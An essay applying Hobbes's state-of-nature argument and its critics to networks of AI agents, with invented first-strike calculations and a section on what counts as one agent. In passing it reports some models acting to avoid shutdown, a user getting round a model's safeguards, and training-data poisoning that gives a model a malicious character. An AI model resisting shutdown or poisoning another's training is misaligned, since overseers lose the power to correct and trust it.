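# Are populations of AI agents more like Hobbes's individuals than like states?

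## Hobbes's argument and the question about AI agents

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), an English philosopher who lived through the English Civil War, argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who live without a government fall into war with one another. He wanted to explain why almost any government is better than none. He started from a state of nature, the condition of parties who have no common power over them to keep the peace. He thought the way out was an authority strong enough to make all parties keep their agreements. Writers on international relations have argued ever since over whether the same holds for states, which also have no authority over them yet coexist much of the time.

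An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Agents with different owners now meet on networks where nobody is in charge of them all. Several writers have compared them with Hobbes's individuals, but hardly anyone seems to have asked whether the usual reasons for exempting states from his argument also apply to agents. The answer isn't obvious, because agents resemble people in some of the respects that mattered to Hobbes and states in others.

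### The argument of *Leviathan*, chapter 13

Hobbes begins with equality, which in physical terms means equal vulnerability. He grants that some people are stronger or quicker than others, but argues that no such advantage makes anyone safe, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He argues separately that people's minds are equal, because practical judgement comes from experience, and people who apply themselves equally for the same time gain equal experience. He adds, half joking, that wisdom must be evenly spread, since everyone is content with his own share. He excludes from this claim science, the skill of reasoning from general rules, which he thinks very few people have.

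Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want. If two of them want something that they cannot both have, they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other. In Hobbes's example, anyone who plants, sows or builds on a good site can expect others to join forces and take the crop, and perhaps his life or liberty too. The invaders then face the same danger from others.

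So the farmer has a reason to move before the others do. Hobbes calls this "anticipation": a man uses force or wiles to master everyone he can, until he sees no power left that could endanger him. Hobbes regards this as ordinary self-preservation. He assumes only that a few people enjoy conquest for its own sake. Others, who "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", must then seek power too, because they cannot survive for long on defence alone. Weltman argues in *Nasty, Brutish, and Short* that even someone with no wish to attack is a danger, since he cannot trust his neighbours and may attack them first to be safe.

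Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people invade for gain, distrust (which he calls "diffidence") makes them invade for safety, and glory makes them fight for reputation, over trifles like a word, a smile or a different opinion. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, trace the list back to Thucydides, who named greed, fear and honour. They note that game theory helps to explain honour by showing why a reputation is worth fighting for. An AI agent with no vanity might therefore still benefit from being known to retaliate.

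Hobbes defines war as a period in which everyone knows that the others are disposed to fight and nobody has assurance to the contrary, even if no fighting occurs. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Much of the damage comes from people no longer farming, shipping goods or building, because they can't count on keeping the proceeds.

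Hobbes reminds readers who find this too dark that they lock their doors at night, and their chests even at home, in a country with laws and armed officers. He doesn't believe the whole world ever lived in such a war. His examples are the peoples of America as he imagined them, societies that have fallen into civil war, and kings, who always keep their weapons pointed at each other. But he adds that kings spare their subjects the misery that individuals without a master suffer.

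For Hobbes, it is hard to leave the state of nature because nobody can do it alone. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, he tells each person to give up his right to everything, provided that others do the same, because anyone who did so alone would become prey to the rest. Promises don't solve this, because people keep them only when they fear the consequences of breaking them. Hobbes concludes that people need a sovereign powerful enough to make them fear those consequences.

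Scholars disagree about what causes the war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* sets out several readings. People may be short-sighted. They may be fully rational but stuck in something like a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Or a few proud and spiteful people may wreck a peace that everyone else would have kept. If pride and spite cause the war, AI agents without those passions might avoid it, but if the situation causes it, calm and clever agents would fare no better than calm and clever people. The same entry raises the possibility that competition, distrust and glory are as disastrous among small groups as among individuals, in which case Hobbes's parties need not be single persons.

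### The domestic analogy

The step from individuals to states is called the domestic analogy. *Reflections on the domestic analogy* (1986) quotes in full the standard definition, which the international relations theorist Hedley Bull gave in *Society and Anarchy in International Relations* (1966). Bull defines it as an argument "from the experience of individual men in domestic society to the experience of states". Individuals need to "stand in awe of a common power in order to live in peace", and the argument takes this as a reason to think that states must do the same. Anyone who accepts it has to want the institutions of domestic society on a universal scale.

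Grewal (2016), in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, connects the first use of the term "domestic analogy" with Charles Manning and credits Bull with bringing it into general academic discussion. He also stresses that Hobbes likened states to individuals in the state of nature but never claimed that a common power over states was the way to avoid war between them.

"Analogy" is a slightly misleading word for this, because Bull was defining an inference about what states must do. The inference fails if states lack whatever made a common power necessary for individuals. Critics say that they do lack it, since states are hard to destroy, unequal and largely self-sufficient. The same test for AI agents is whether they have the particular features that made Hobbes's individuals so dangerous to each other, since a general likeness to people or to governments does not settle the question.

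### When striking first pays

Hobbes's "anticipation" reappeared in nuclear strategy. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational players who understand their predicament could still fall victim to it. He was interested in a "multiplier" effect, in which a small initial chance of attack grows because each side fears the other's fear.

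A party must choose between waiting and striking without knowing what the other side will do. A short calculation makes this trade-off exact, though its numbers are invented and it is simpler than one a strategist would use.

- Waiting is worth 1 if the other side holds back.
- Waiting is worth r if the other side strikes. This is a low number, since the victim loses most of what it had.
- Striking first is worth s, whatever the other side was planning. This is less than 1, because fighting costs something even for the winner.
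- The chance that the other side strikes is q.

On average, waiting is worth (1 − q) × 1 + q × r, which simplifies to 1 − q(1 − r). Striking pays when s is larger than that. Rearranging gives the first-strike condition:

q > (1 − s) / (1 − r)

The numerator is what a party gives up by attacking a neighbour who would have left it alone, and the denominator is what it loses by waiting for a neighbour who then attacks. With s = 0.8 and r = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. A party that puts the chance of attack at one in five will wait, but at one in four it will strike, even though it would rather have peace and thinks the other side is probably peaceful.

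The threshold is very sensitive to s and r. If the victim can survive an attack and retaliate, s falls. If the party making the calculation has a buffer that delays or absorbs attacks, such as territory for a state or an isolated machine for a program, r rises.

| Situation | s | r | Striking pays when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No buffer, and the victim cannot answer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| The victim survives and answers | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
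| The party has a buffer of its own | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.6 | Never |

In the last row the formula gives 1.25, which is higher than any probability can be, so such a party does better to wait even if it is certain that an attack is coming.

If only one party has a buffer, that party can wait more safely, but it also has little to fear from retaliation, so its s might be as high as 0.95. With r at 0.6, its threshold drops to 0.125, lower than when neither party has a buffer. Inequality can therefore make the stronger party quicker to attack, at least with these numbers.

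The same arithmetic illustrates Schelling's multiplier. Suppose that 15 parties in 100 attack no matter what, out of greed or a taste for conquest, and that everyone knows it. Most parties have a threshold of 0.22, so they would wait. But another 10 in 100 are more nervous, with s at 0.9 and a threshold of 0.11, and they attack because 0.15 exceeds that threshold. The share of attackers is now 0.25, which is above 0.22, so the other 75 attack too, although they would all have preferred peace.

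The condition covers fewer situations than Hobbes's definition of war. Below the threshold nobody attacks, but the parties may still be arming and watching each other, which Hobbes already counts as war.

### Agents, instances, weights and operators

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a given text. Suppose a freight company uses an agent to rebook delayed shipments. Ordinary software gives the model the goal and a list of delays, and the model returns an action, such as looking up a sailing or emailing a port. The software carries out the action, gives the model the result, and repeats this until every shipment has a new booking.

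The model itself is a file containing a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer produced through training. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run any number of copies. Each running copy, with its own task and memory, is called an instance. If forty shipments are late, the company can start forty instances with the same weights, but none of them has a record of what the others are doing unless the company connects them.

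The company is the operator, the organisation that runs the agents and controls the machines they run on. Often it rents the model from a developer who keeps the weights, and control is then split between them. The company can stop any of its forty instances, so it is a master of sorts over its own agents, but it has no such power over the port's or the insurer's agents.

Two recent works start from this gap. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) considers independent agents on the open internet, each serving its own user, with no shared rules or way of resolving disputes. It argues that they do not form a society, however often they interact. *AgentCity* (2026) cites Hobbes's remark that covenants without the sword are only words, and observes that no single sovereign can enforce cooperation in decentralised systems. It proposes writing the rules into smart contracts, programs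 that apply them automatically. Neither point shows that such agents would fight, because Hobbes's argument also requires that the parties endanger each other, not only that they lack a master.

*Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) calls it "very plausible" that Hobbes's equality and individualism apply equally to AI. Its subject is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and reward in a shared environment. Hobbes had argued that even a father rules his child by consent, and the paper adds that agents lack even a father's natural tendency to protect his child, unless a convention supplies something like it. This is a reasonable argument for individualism. The case for equality is weaker because it relies on the field's usual assumption that agents are rational and self-interested, and two such agents can still be very unequal in what they can do to each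 other.

### Why the comparison is open

Copying makes it unclear who the parties are. Hobbes's individual has one body and dies once. If an operator keeps the weights on a second machine, it can restart an agent that an attacker has shut down, which would lower s (whether the restarted agent is the same one is a separate question). Copies might also be ready-made allies, whereas Hobbes's weak man had to find his, but they may not act together. The blogger Sean Goedecke discusses a case in which a model found a reason why cooperating would help its own task. He takes this to suggest that current models neither cooperate by default nor treat other instances' tasks as their own. This is only one case, and a developer could presumably train models to do both. If copies did act as one, a population of agents would consist of a few large blocs and look rather like a system of states; otherwise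 it is closer to Hobbes's crowd of individuals.

Speed could make war among AI agents more or less likely. A program can act in a fraction of a second, while the people responsible for it may take hours to notice. An attack that ends before the victim's operator notices closely fits Hobbes's "secret machination", and it raises s. But fast agents can also repair damage quickly and check on each other often, which could give them the assurance of peace that ends war in Hobbes's sense.

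Hobbes's argument for equality fits AI agents less well than the rest of his reasoning. He thought that minds are roughly equal because equal time gives equal experience. An operator running a thousand instances gets a thousand hours of experience in an hour, and if it pools the records or trains on them, its agents may become far more capable than a rival's. The agents might still be equally vulnerable. Hobbes's claim about strength was only that the weak can kill the strong, and whether a small model can disable a much larger one by stealth or in a group would have to be tested.

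A state also has territory, and an invader needs time to cross its frontiers. An agent has no land, but it does occupy machines, and two agents cannot use the same processor at full capacity at once, so they still have something to fight over. An operator can protect an agent by running it on a machine cut off from every network, where an attacker will have trouble reaching it, but the agent then can't do most of the work the operator wanted it for.

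## Why critics say states need no master

Hobbes supplied the main exception to his argument. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he writes that kings stand "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts, garrisons and guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. But their subjects escape the misery of masterless individuals, he says, because kings "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects".

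Hobbes meant more than manufacturing by "industry." Rolf (2013), in *Order and Justice on an International Scale*, reads the word alongside Hobbes's list of what people lack in the state of nature, from farming to arts and letters. The subjects of quarrelling kings have all of these and live in relative safety. Hobbes's word "thereby" suggests that the forts that make a king look warlike also protect the farms behind them.

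The kings are still at war in Hobbes's sense. In *On the Citizen*, an earlier book, he says commonwealths (his word for states) are enemies even when they aren't fighting, since enemies also make truces. Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, takes this as evidence that Hobbes expected long quiet periods between states but thought their peace agreements fragile.

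Hobbes tells individuals to submit to a common sovereign, but he never tells kings to do the same. Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, points out that a covenant among sovereigns doesn't seem to have occurred to him, and that the only universal kingdom he discusses is God's. Many readers have thought this inconsistent, because the pressures that drive individuals to accept a sovereign should also drive states to accept a world government. Bull isn't sure that it is, since individuals join together partly to resist attack from outside, and mankind as a whole has no outside enemy. McCormack (2019), in *Structural Analogies in International Relations*, reaches a similar conclusion from kinship societies, in which groups combine when they face a common threat. Without a global threat, he thinks, a global political union is unlikely to form.

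But Hobbes had no objection in principle to a master over states. Bull notes that a person captured by a foreign conqueror may submit to him if the conqueror is willing to protect them, so Hobbes's theory gives no good reason to resist a conqueror who is close to ruling the world. Immanuel Kant at first went further than Hobbes. According to *Thomas Hobbes and the external relations of states* (1979), Kant assumed that the unsociability that forced people to create states also existed between states, which would therefore need a federation resembling a state. He later came to think that the federation would have to be a different kind of thing from a state.

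### Five reasons

In his one sentence about industry, Hobbes says that kings can do without a master but hardly explains why. Later writers gave reasons, which Rolf sorts into self-sufficiency, invulnerability and inequality. Two more deserve a separate place: territory, which is implicit in Hobbes's remark about frontiers, and the expectation of reciprocity, which matters to writers who think that states form a kind of society.

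1. States are hard to kill at one blow, so a state that waits and then suffers an attack will usually survive.
2. States are unequal, so the strongest have little to fear from the weakest.
3. States are self-sufficient, in that their people can live tolerably without help from abroad.
4. States have territory, which an attacker must cross before it reaches anything vital.
5. States are few and long-lived, so each can expect its neighbours to repay good and bad treatment later.

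In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Charles Beitz set out the conditions under which international relations would resemble Hobbes's state of nature. States would have to be the only actors that count, be roughly equal in power, be independent of each other in their internal affairs, and have no reliable expectation that others will follow rules that nobody enforces. He argued that the world does not meet these conditions. His list overlaps with the one above, but he thinks independence makes states more like Hobbes's individuals, whereas the critics who stress self-sufficiency think it makes states less like them.

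### Surviving the first blow

The oldest of these arguments comes from the Dutch philosopher Spinoza, who was a generation younger than Hobbes. In his *Political Treatise* he says that two commonwealths stand towards each other as two men do in the state of nature, except that a commonwealth can guard itself against being overpowered, which a man cannot do because he sleeps every day, is often ill, and eventually grows old.

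In Hobbes's account, a weak man can kill a strong one partly because everyone has to sleep. A state can always keep watch because its members take turns. Spinoza distinguishes states from individuals in the state of nature only by this ability to defend themselves. He still calls two commonwealths natural enemies and says that either may lawfully make war whenever it wants to.

Bull built on this, as Rolf recounts, with two ideas from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general and theorist of war. One is that the result of a war is never absolute. Death is final for a person, but a state that has lost a war can recover and try again. The other is that war is always a series of separate actions rather than a single instantaneous blow. Both sides can reconsider after each action, whereas a killer may need only one action and a few seconds.

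The first-strike condition depends heavily on how much damage an attack does. For Hobbes's individuals, r, the value of having waited and then suffered an attack, was about 0.1. Suppose that a state loses a province and some trade but keeps nine-tenths of what peace would have given it, so that r is 0.9. If s, the value of striking first, stays at 0.8, the threshold for q, the probability of attack, is 0.2 / 0.1, or 2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so striking first is never better than waiting.

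Whenever r is greater than s, striking first never pays, because even the worst result of waiting is better than the result of striking. But r = 0.9 does not guarantee this. If war does the attacker little harm, with s at 0.95, the threshold falls to 0.5, and a state will strike if it thinks war is more likely than not. Bull's argument therefore requires that war do significant harm to the side that starts it, as well as being survivable for the other.

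It also matters what we count as the state when we apply the 0.9. Rolf observes that states rarely die if a state is its population, but die much more often if it is its territory or its ruler. The partitions of Poland in the late eighteenth century removed the Polish state from the map, but the Polish people survived. Bull conceded in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that wars have occasionally wiped out whole societies.

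Hobbes thought that a state ended when its sovereign lost power, but that this need not be a catastrophe for the subjects. Jaede shows that in all of Hobbes's main political works, a defeated people is free to submit to the victor, who has reason to accept them because he can't rule people who don't trust him with their safety. The state can thus dissolve and re-form under someone else. Conquest can still be terrible, and Hobbes mentions how many people Cromwell's army killed in Ireland.

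The ruler is worse off than his subjects. Hobbes compares him to the head, where an enemy usually aims, and remarks in his history of the Civil War that a deposed sovereign threatens those who deposed him for as long as he lives. So r may be 0.9 for the subjects and 0.1 for the person who decides whether to go to war, and a frightened king might attack to save himself when his people would do better to wait. Jaede nevertheless thinks that fear for their own survival does not compel sovereigns to fight, because neighbours of similar strength deter each other. That argument is separate from the one about the durability of states.

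Nuclear weapons are the obvious difficulty for Spinoza and Bull, because a state can keep constant guard and still lose its cities in an afternoon. Jaede notes that Howard Warrender, in a 1957 book on Hobbes, and David Gauthier, in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), were among the writers who considered whether the spread of such weapons could eventually make states equally vulnerable. If a small state with a few warheads can destroy a large one, then states are like Hobbes's individuals, among whom the weakest can kill the strongest.

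This doesn't by itself bring back Hobbes's war, because the threshold also depends on s. With r at 0.05, close to total loss, s might be 0.7 if a surprise attack would also destroy the victim's weapons, which puts the threshold at about 0.32. If the victim's weapons survive and it fires back, s might be 0.1, and the threshold rises to about 0.95. The states are equally easy to destroy in both cases, but in the second, attacking first is nearly as bad as being attacked. Hobbes's individuals are in the first position, since a man killed in his sleep cannot hit back.

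Rolf adds total war and international terrorism to the developments that have undermined the exemption of states. He argues that seventeenth-century armies could protect life inside a state in a way that no army can now. Terrorism is also hard to deter, because a victim that can't tell who its attackers are or where they live can't punish them, so s stays high.

### Inequality and its opposite

Jaede cites Mark Heller's article *The Use & Abuse of Hobbes* (1980), among other works, for the point that states are not equally vulnerable because they differ so much in power. In Rolf's summary, Bull develops this point by arguing that a weak state cannot hurt a strong one as a weak man can hurt a strong man, because the strong state is never asleep. Great powers therefore do not fear violent death at the hands of small ones and need no common power to protect them.

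That explains why the strong don't ask for a master, but the weak have as much to fear as ever. McCormack also questions the common assumption that states are "like units", and examines how states at the head of international hierarchies differ from those inside them. If such hierarchies are real, inequality has already put some small states under something like a local master.

Jaede argues almost the reverse. He collects passages where Hobbes discusses how many people must join a commonwealth for it to be safe. Hobbes gives no fixed number, but says there must be enough that the enemy's advantage is not conspicuous enough to tempt him to attack. In the late *Dialogue* on the common laws of England, Hobbes says that mutual fear may keep states quiet for a while, but that "upon every visible advantage they will invade one another". He says the most visible advantage comes when one nation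 obeys its king and the other does not, and that an empty treasury also encourages invasion.

Jaede infers that a rough equality between states makes them safer. He calls this equality artificial because it depends on each state having a similar number of obedient subjects, which is a political achievement and can lapse. A large country that falls into rebellion stops being the equal of a small united one. Natural equality, the kind people are born with, causes distrust and preemptive attacks, while artificial equality discourages war. Jaede says he knows of no earlier writer on Hobbes who considered this possibility. Hobbes never states it as a theory, and the passages come from several books written for other purposes, but they agree with each other.

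Critics like Heller and Bull say that states can live without a master because they are unequal, while Jaede says that they can live together because they are roughly equal. Part of this conflict disappears because "equality" has two meanings here. Hobbes's individuals are equal in how easily they can kill each other, like two people with knives. Jaede's states are equal in how likely they are to win a war, and neither can win it quickly, as with two countries that have similar armies and a mountain range between them.

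A real disagreement remains about motives. The value of striking, s, depends on the chance of winning and on what victory and defeat are worth. In the last two columns of the table below, defeat is worth 0.2 to the attacker. In the next-to-last column, victory is worth 0.95, so a party would prefer to be left in peace and fights only out of fear. In the last column, victory is worth 1.3 because there is something to take. All the numbers are invented.

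| Who strikes whom | Chance of winning | r | Striking pays when q exceeds (victory worth 0.95) | Striking pays when q exceeds (victory worth 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person strikes another who is off guard | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.14 | Always pays |
| A state strikes its equal | 0.50 | 0.6 | Never pays | 0.63 |
| A strong state strikes a weak one | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.88 | Always pays |
| A weak state strikes a strong one | 0.05 | 0.3 | Never pays | Never pays |

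When fear is the only motive, states stay fairly peaceful whether or not they are equally strong. A strong state will attack only if it is almost sure that the weak one is about to, and the weak state would be foolish to attack at all. Once there is something to gain, the strong state attacks even a neighbour it knows to be harmless. A state with an equal rival still holds back unless it thinks the rival is more likely than not to attack.

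Bull's point is therefore about distrust, the second of Hobbes's causes of quarrel, and Jaede's is mostly about competition, the first. Inequality makes strong states feel safer but leaves weak ones vulnerable. It can explain why no world government exists, since the states powerful enough to create one feel no need for it, but it is no reason to expect peace.

Hobbes doubted that victory was often worth more than peace. He wrote in *On the Citizen* that "as a means of gain, military activity is like gambling", and that most people who try it end up poorer, though he knew that Rome and Athens had taken enough in war to hand out money to their poorer citizens. Conquered lands that never properly join the conqueror's state can cost more than they bring in. Jaede also finds that Hobbes recommended trade as the less risky way to get foreign goods, and suggested that kings who want glory could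 seek it in music or poetry.

But this is advice to rulers, and Hobbes gives it because they so often do otherwise. He says in *Leviathan* that states enlarge their dominions "upon all pretences of danger", and he doesn't suggest that they will stop.

### Self-sufficiency

Emmerich de Vattel, an eighteenth-century jurist, made the economic argument for the exemption. He argued that individuals can accomplish little alone and can hardly manage without civil society. Once enough of them unite under a government, they can meet most of their needs themselves, so he concluded that nations need a civil society far less than individuals do. Rolf, who quotes him at length, finds the same view in Hegel.

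Hobbes disagreed with the premise, writing that no territory, unless it is very large, produces everything a commonwealth needs. Rousseau, in a passage that Rolf sets against Hegel's, reversed the comparison. He argued that a man can keep his full strength without anyone's help, because the earth grows more than enough of what he needs. States, though each could support itself if it had to, have much closer relations with each other than men naturally do.

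Vattel's premise is also less plausible now. Rolf points out that whole countries specialise in manufacturing, trade or finance, and he doubts that states can thrive in the long run without some cooperation. Spinoza had already treated independence as a matter of degree. He held that a commonwealth is independent as far as it can protect itself from others, and dependent as far as it fears another's power or needs another's help.

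Dependence between states could count for or against their needing a master. A state that needs its neighbour's grain has a reason to keep the neighbour alive and a reason to seize its fields. Vattel thought need drives people to accept a master, so a state that needs nothing can do without one. Beitz took mutual need as evidence that states have already left the condition Hobbes described, because they have built up habits of dealing with each other. Both could be right about different cases, since two trading countries with many other partners are in a different position from a country that gets all its water from one river.

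Self-sufficiency probably matters less to the argument than the other reasons. Hobbes lists the desire for a comfortable life among the passions that incline people to peace, but Rolf argues that fear of violent death is the decisive motive, and in *On the Citizen* the only one. Even self-sufficient states would therefore need a master if they were as easy to kill as people are.

### Territory

The forts, garrisons and guns in Hobbes's passage about gladiators are all "upon the frontiers", which puts the danger at some distance from the people it threatens. Jaede notes that Hobbes offers these defences as evidence of hostility, but that they may also stop a hostile neighbour from attacking.

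Territory and durability both raise r, but they are different. A state is durable if it can recover from losses, as a large population can. Territory keeps the attacker away from most of what a state has to lose, and gives the defender time to call up reserves, find allies or offer terms. Clausewitz's separate actions are separate largely because armies have to march. An invader who takes a border town on Monday cannot reach the capital on Tuesday.

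Frontiers also make preparations for war easier to see. Hobbes's kings keep "continual spies upon their neighbours", and an army massing near a border is hard to hide from spies. A king can therefore make some estimate of q from their reports. If they see no preparations, he has some reason to stay calm, though never complete assurance. An individual in the state of nature often gets no warning, since his killer may act by what Hobbes calls secret machination.

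Land also gives states something to fight about. Hobbes expected states to need more of it as their populations grew, and he allowed them to settle colonies by force, provided they only made the inhabitants live closer together and did not exterminate them. Someone who owns nothing but his life has less that others want, though he may also have less to lose. So territory makes attacking out of fear less rewarding but attacking out of greed more so.

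A frontier protects only against attackers who have to cross it. Missiles travel between continents in about half an hour, which leaves no time to bring up reserves or negotiate. A frontier also does not stop an attacker who is already inside, and Hobbes thought a state's worst danger came from within. Bull remarks that Hobbes seems to have believed civil strife was more terrible than strife between states, and to have recommended all-powerful sovereigns even though this made peace between states harder.

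### Reciprocity between a few lasting parties

No higher authority enforces agreements between states, but states make them anyway and keep many of them. One explanation is that each state expects to go on dealing with the same few others.

A simple calculation shows why this could work. Suppose a party gains 3 once by breaking an agreement, then loses 1 in every later year that the two would still have dealt with each other. Let p be the chance, each year, that their dealings last another year. The expected number of further years is p / (1 − p). Breaking the agreement is a mistake if that number is greater than 3, which happens when p is above 0.75. Two neighbouring states with p at 0.99 can expect 99 more years. Two strangers with an even chance of meeting again can expect only one, so they will cheat.

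The number of parties matters as well as their lifespan. A cheat among thousands can look for someone who hasn't heard of him, but a state that breaks treaties soon runs out of neighbours who will trust it. It also helps that states know whom they are dealing with. Jaede gives the example of the English Parliament after it won the Civil War, when the ambassadors of Portugal and Spain presented themselves and so acknowledged its power. Although the king was dead, both countries still knew who governed England and whom to hold to a promise.

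Spinoza was blunter about treaties. He thought a treaty lasts only as long as the fear of harm or hope of gain that led to it. Once that motive is gone, either side may break its word without treachery, and a state that complains of deception should blame its own folly for trusting another state with its safety. This is consistent with the calculation above, in which a party keeps its word only while the future is worth more than the betrayal. But he added that the more commonwealths join a common treaty, the less each has to fear from the others and the more each must follow the general will. So he thought having more states helps, provided they have already made an agreement.

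In *The Anarchical Society*, Bull distinguished a system of states, which take each other's behaviour into account, from a society of states, which also recognise common interests, think that common rules bind them, and work together in institutions like diplomacy. He argued that modern states have always been partly a society, and that this, as well as self-interest, helps keep order among them. If he was right, states have a source of order that Hobbes's individuals lack, so they have less need of a master.

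The evidence for the second half of that claim is weaker than for the first. *Class on Hedley Bull*, a set of teaching notes on the book, accepts that states share rules and appeal to them, but doubts that the rules cause much of the order. Bull cites Nazi Germany, which respected ordinary rules in dealing with its allies, and the notes reply that the same might be said of Mongol invaders. Realists, who explain international politics by power and interest, can accept that shared rules exist and say that strong states spread the ones that suit them.

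Bull's suggestion that states feel obliged to justify their actions in terms other states accept seems more promising. If he is right, even a government that only wants a pretext must rule out actions for which it can't find one. This might restrain states somewhat, but Bull gives no examples, so it's hard to know how much.

### A common power in Europe

If states need no common power because they are durable, unequal and self-sufficient, then states that lose those features should start to want one. Rolf argues that this happened in western Europe. After two world wars, countries there could no longer feel safe from each other, and their economies had come to depend on trade. In 1951 six of them founded the European Coal and Steel Community, whose High Authority stood above the member governments in matters of coal and steel. Rolf thinks they created it for reasons similar to those in *Leviathan*.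 He doesn't expect the whole world to follow, because he thinks the regional and global cases are too different.

The example indirectly supports the critics' reasons, since states accepted a common authority where those reasons had weakened. It is weaker evidence that the states needed a master in Hobbes's sense. Coal and steel were the materials of war, so control over them somewhat affected whether the members could fight. But the High Authority had no army, and the treaty that created it ultimately depended on the members' own governments for enforcement. Hobbes would have said that nothing stopped them from breaking it.

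## What counts as one AI agent, and as its death

Most of the critics' reasons for exempting states depend on what a party loses when someone attacks it. Hobbes hardly needed to define the party when it was a man, but an AI agent has no such obvious boundary, and whether an attacker can kill it depends on what we count as the agent.

Hobbes raises the same problem about ships in *The Ship of Theseus*, a passage from his *Elements of Philosophy* (1655). A ship's owners replace its planks one by one until none of the originals is left, and someone keeps the old planks and builds a second ship from them in the same order. If a ship's form determines its identity, both are the same ship, which Hobbes calls absurd. He answers that identity depends on the name under which we ask about a thing. The old Socrates is the same man as the infant, though not the same body, because his actions and thoughts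 still proceed from the same beginning. A city remains the same city as long as its acts come from the same institution, whoever lives there.

Copying software routinely produces the same absurd case as the ship rebuilt from saved planks. An operator can pause an agent, copy its weights, instructions and work record, and then start both versions. Each has an equally good claim to be the earlier agent. If we follow Hobbes's advice, we should ask which name matters for war. The first-strike condition depends on losses, so "one agent" should mean whatever bears those losses and can act to avoid them.

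### Which AI did it?

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) approach the problem from law in *How to Count AIs*. They imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an app speed up a slow internet connection. The agent behind the app, a future version of Anthropic's model Claude, starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and uses a cluster of small, cheap models to test nearby access points. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody can trace the instance that approved the change. The original Claude and its copies might be one agent, since they started out identical, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory.

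The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals so that a penalty falls on whatever produced the harm. In the paper's example, Anna and Betty are identical twins in a town where Anna gets the blame for everything. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them prospers, the law has to treat them as one and punish both.

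The twins also help us think about war, where retaliation takes the place of punishment. The threat of retaliation lowers s, the value of striking first, only if retaliation would harm something the attacker cares about. Suppose one of seventeen copies attacks a rival, and the rival shuts down that copy. If the other copies carry on with the same goal, the retaliation has done the attacker very little harm.

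Arbel and colleagues list several reasons why it is hard to divide AI systems into individual agents. An operator can change an agent's weights, instructions and memory gradually, and people don't agree on when it becomes a different agent. Instances may exist for only a few minutes. Models from different companies work together. Two instances can also behave alike while pursuing different goals, and no one can yet reliably determine those goals from the weights.

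### Four things an attacker might kill

The smallest candidate for one AI agent is a single instance. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a review of the philosophical debate about which part of an AI system, if any, has a mind, describes the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between two kinds of instance. A physical instance is the hardware running a model, and a virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation. A provider may process successive steps of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip serves several conversations at once. An attacker who destroys the chip may therefore interrupt several virtual instances without ending any of them.

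To end an instance, the attacker has to destroy its record. Language models keep nothing from one use to the next, as *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) points out, so developers add a memory to make an agent seem continuous. Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, thinks the written transcript is nearly all that connects one step to the next, and that the lasting character a user seems to be talking to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward many intermediate results about the earlier text. They count 64,000 separate links to what came before when Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, predicts the 101st word or word-fragment.

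The dispute matters less for survival than it seems. If the same model rereads the same transcript, it will rebuild nearly the same intermediate results, so anyone with the transcript and the weights can revive the instance. Without the transcript, a single attack ends the instance permanently, just as it would kill Hobbes's sleeping man.

But instances also end constantly without any attacker, because operators close them when the work is done. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which Claude said that each conversation "sparks a new 'me' into existence", which then dissolves. The user had got round the model's safeguards and steered the talk towards selfhood, so the remark is poor evidence of what Claude is, though it is a good enough description of how instances begin and end. Hobbes's man has reason to fear death at any time, but an agent whose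 only goal is to rebook forty shipments has reason to avoid being closed only until it has rebooked them all.

All the instances of one model together are much harder to kill. An attacker would have to stop every copy on every operator's machines and prevent anyone from starting more, which is closer to exterminating a people than to murder. Chalmers denies that the thing we talk to is the model, partly because the model behaves too differently across contexts to have a single character. A similar objection applies to treating the model as a party to a war. In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a multitude becomes one person only when one representative acts for all of them. The instances of a popular model work for thousands of separate operators and have no such representative.

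A model can also end without anyone stopping any of its instances. Beckmann and Butlin describe "emergent misalignment", in which further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, gives a model a malicious character even in unrelated situations. They take seriously the view that a model's persona, the character it adopts, is part of what makes it one individual. If that view is right, an attacker who slipped bad examples into the training data might end one agent and replace it with another that has the same name and runs on the same machines.

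A model's weights are nearly impossible to destroy once many people have them, since someone would have to delete every copy. But weights do nothing unless someone supplies the computing power to run them. Arbel and colleagues, who compare stolen weights in a folder to "DNA in a test tube", point out that Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid shutdown. If an agent's goals belong to one conversation, however, keeping the weights won't reassure it.

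The remaining candidate is the agent together with its operator. The freight company has the accounts, the records and the money, so it can restart a lost instance within minutes, replace the model with a better one, and still be rebooking shipments next year. The pair resembles Hobbes's city, whose acts remain those of the same institution when its men change. It dies when the company goes bankrupt, loses its data or gives up the work. It is durable in much the way a state is, but a company usually operates under a government and can take an attacker to court, which isn't possible in a state of nature.

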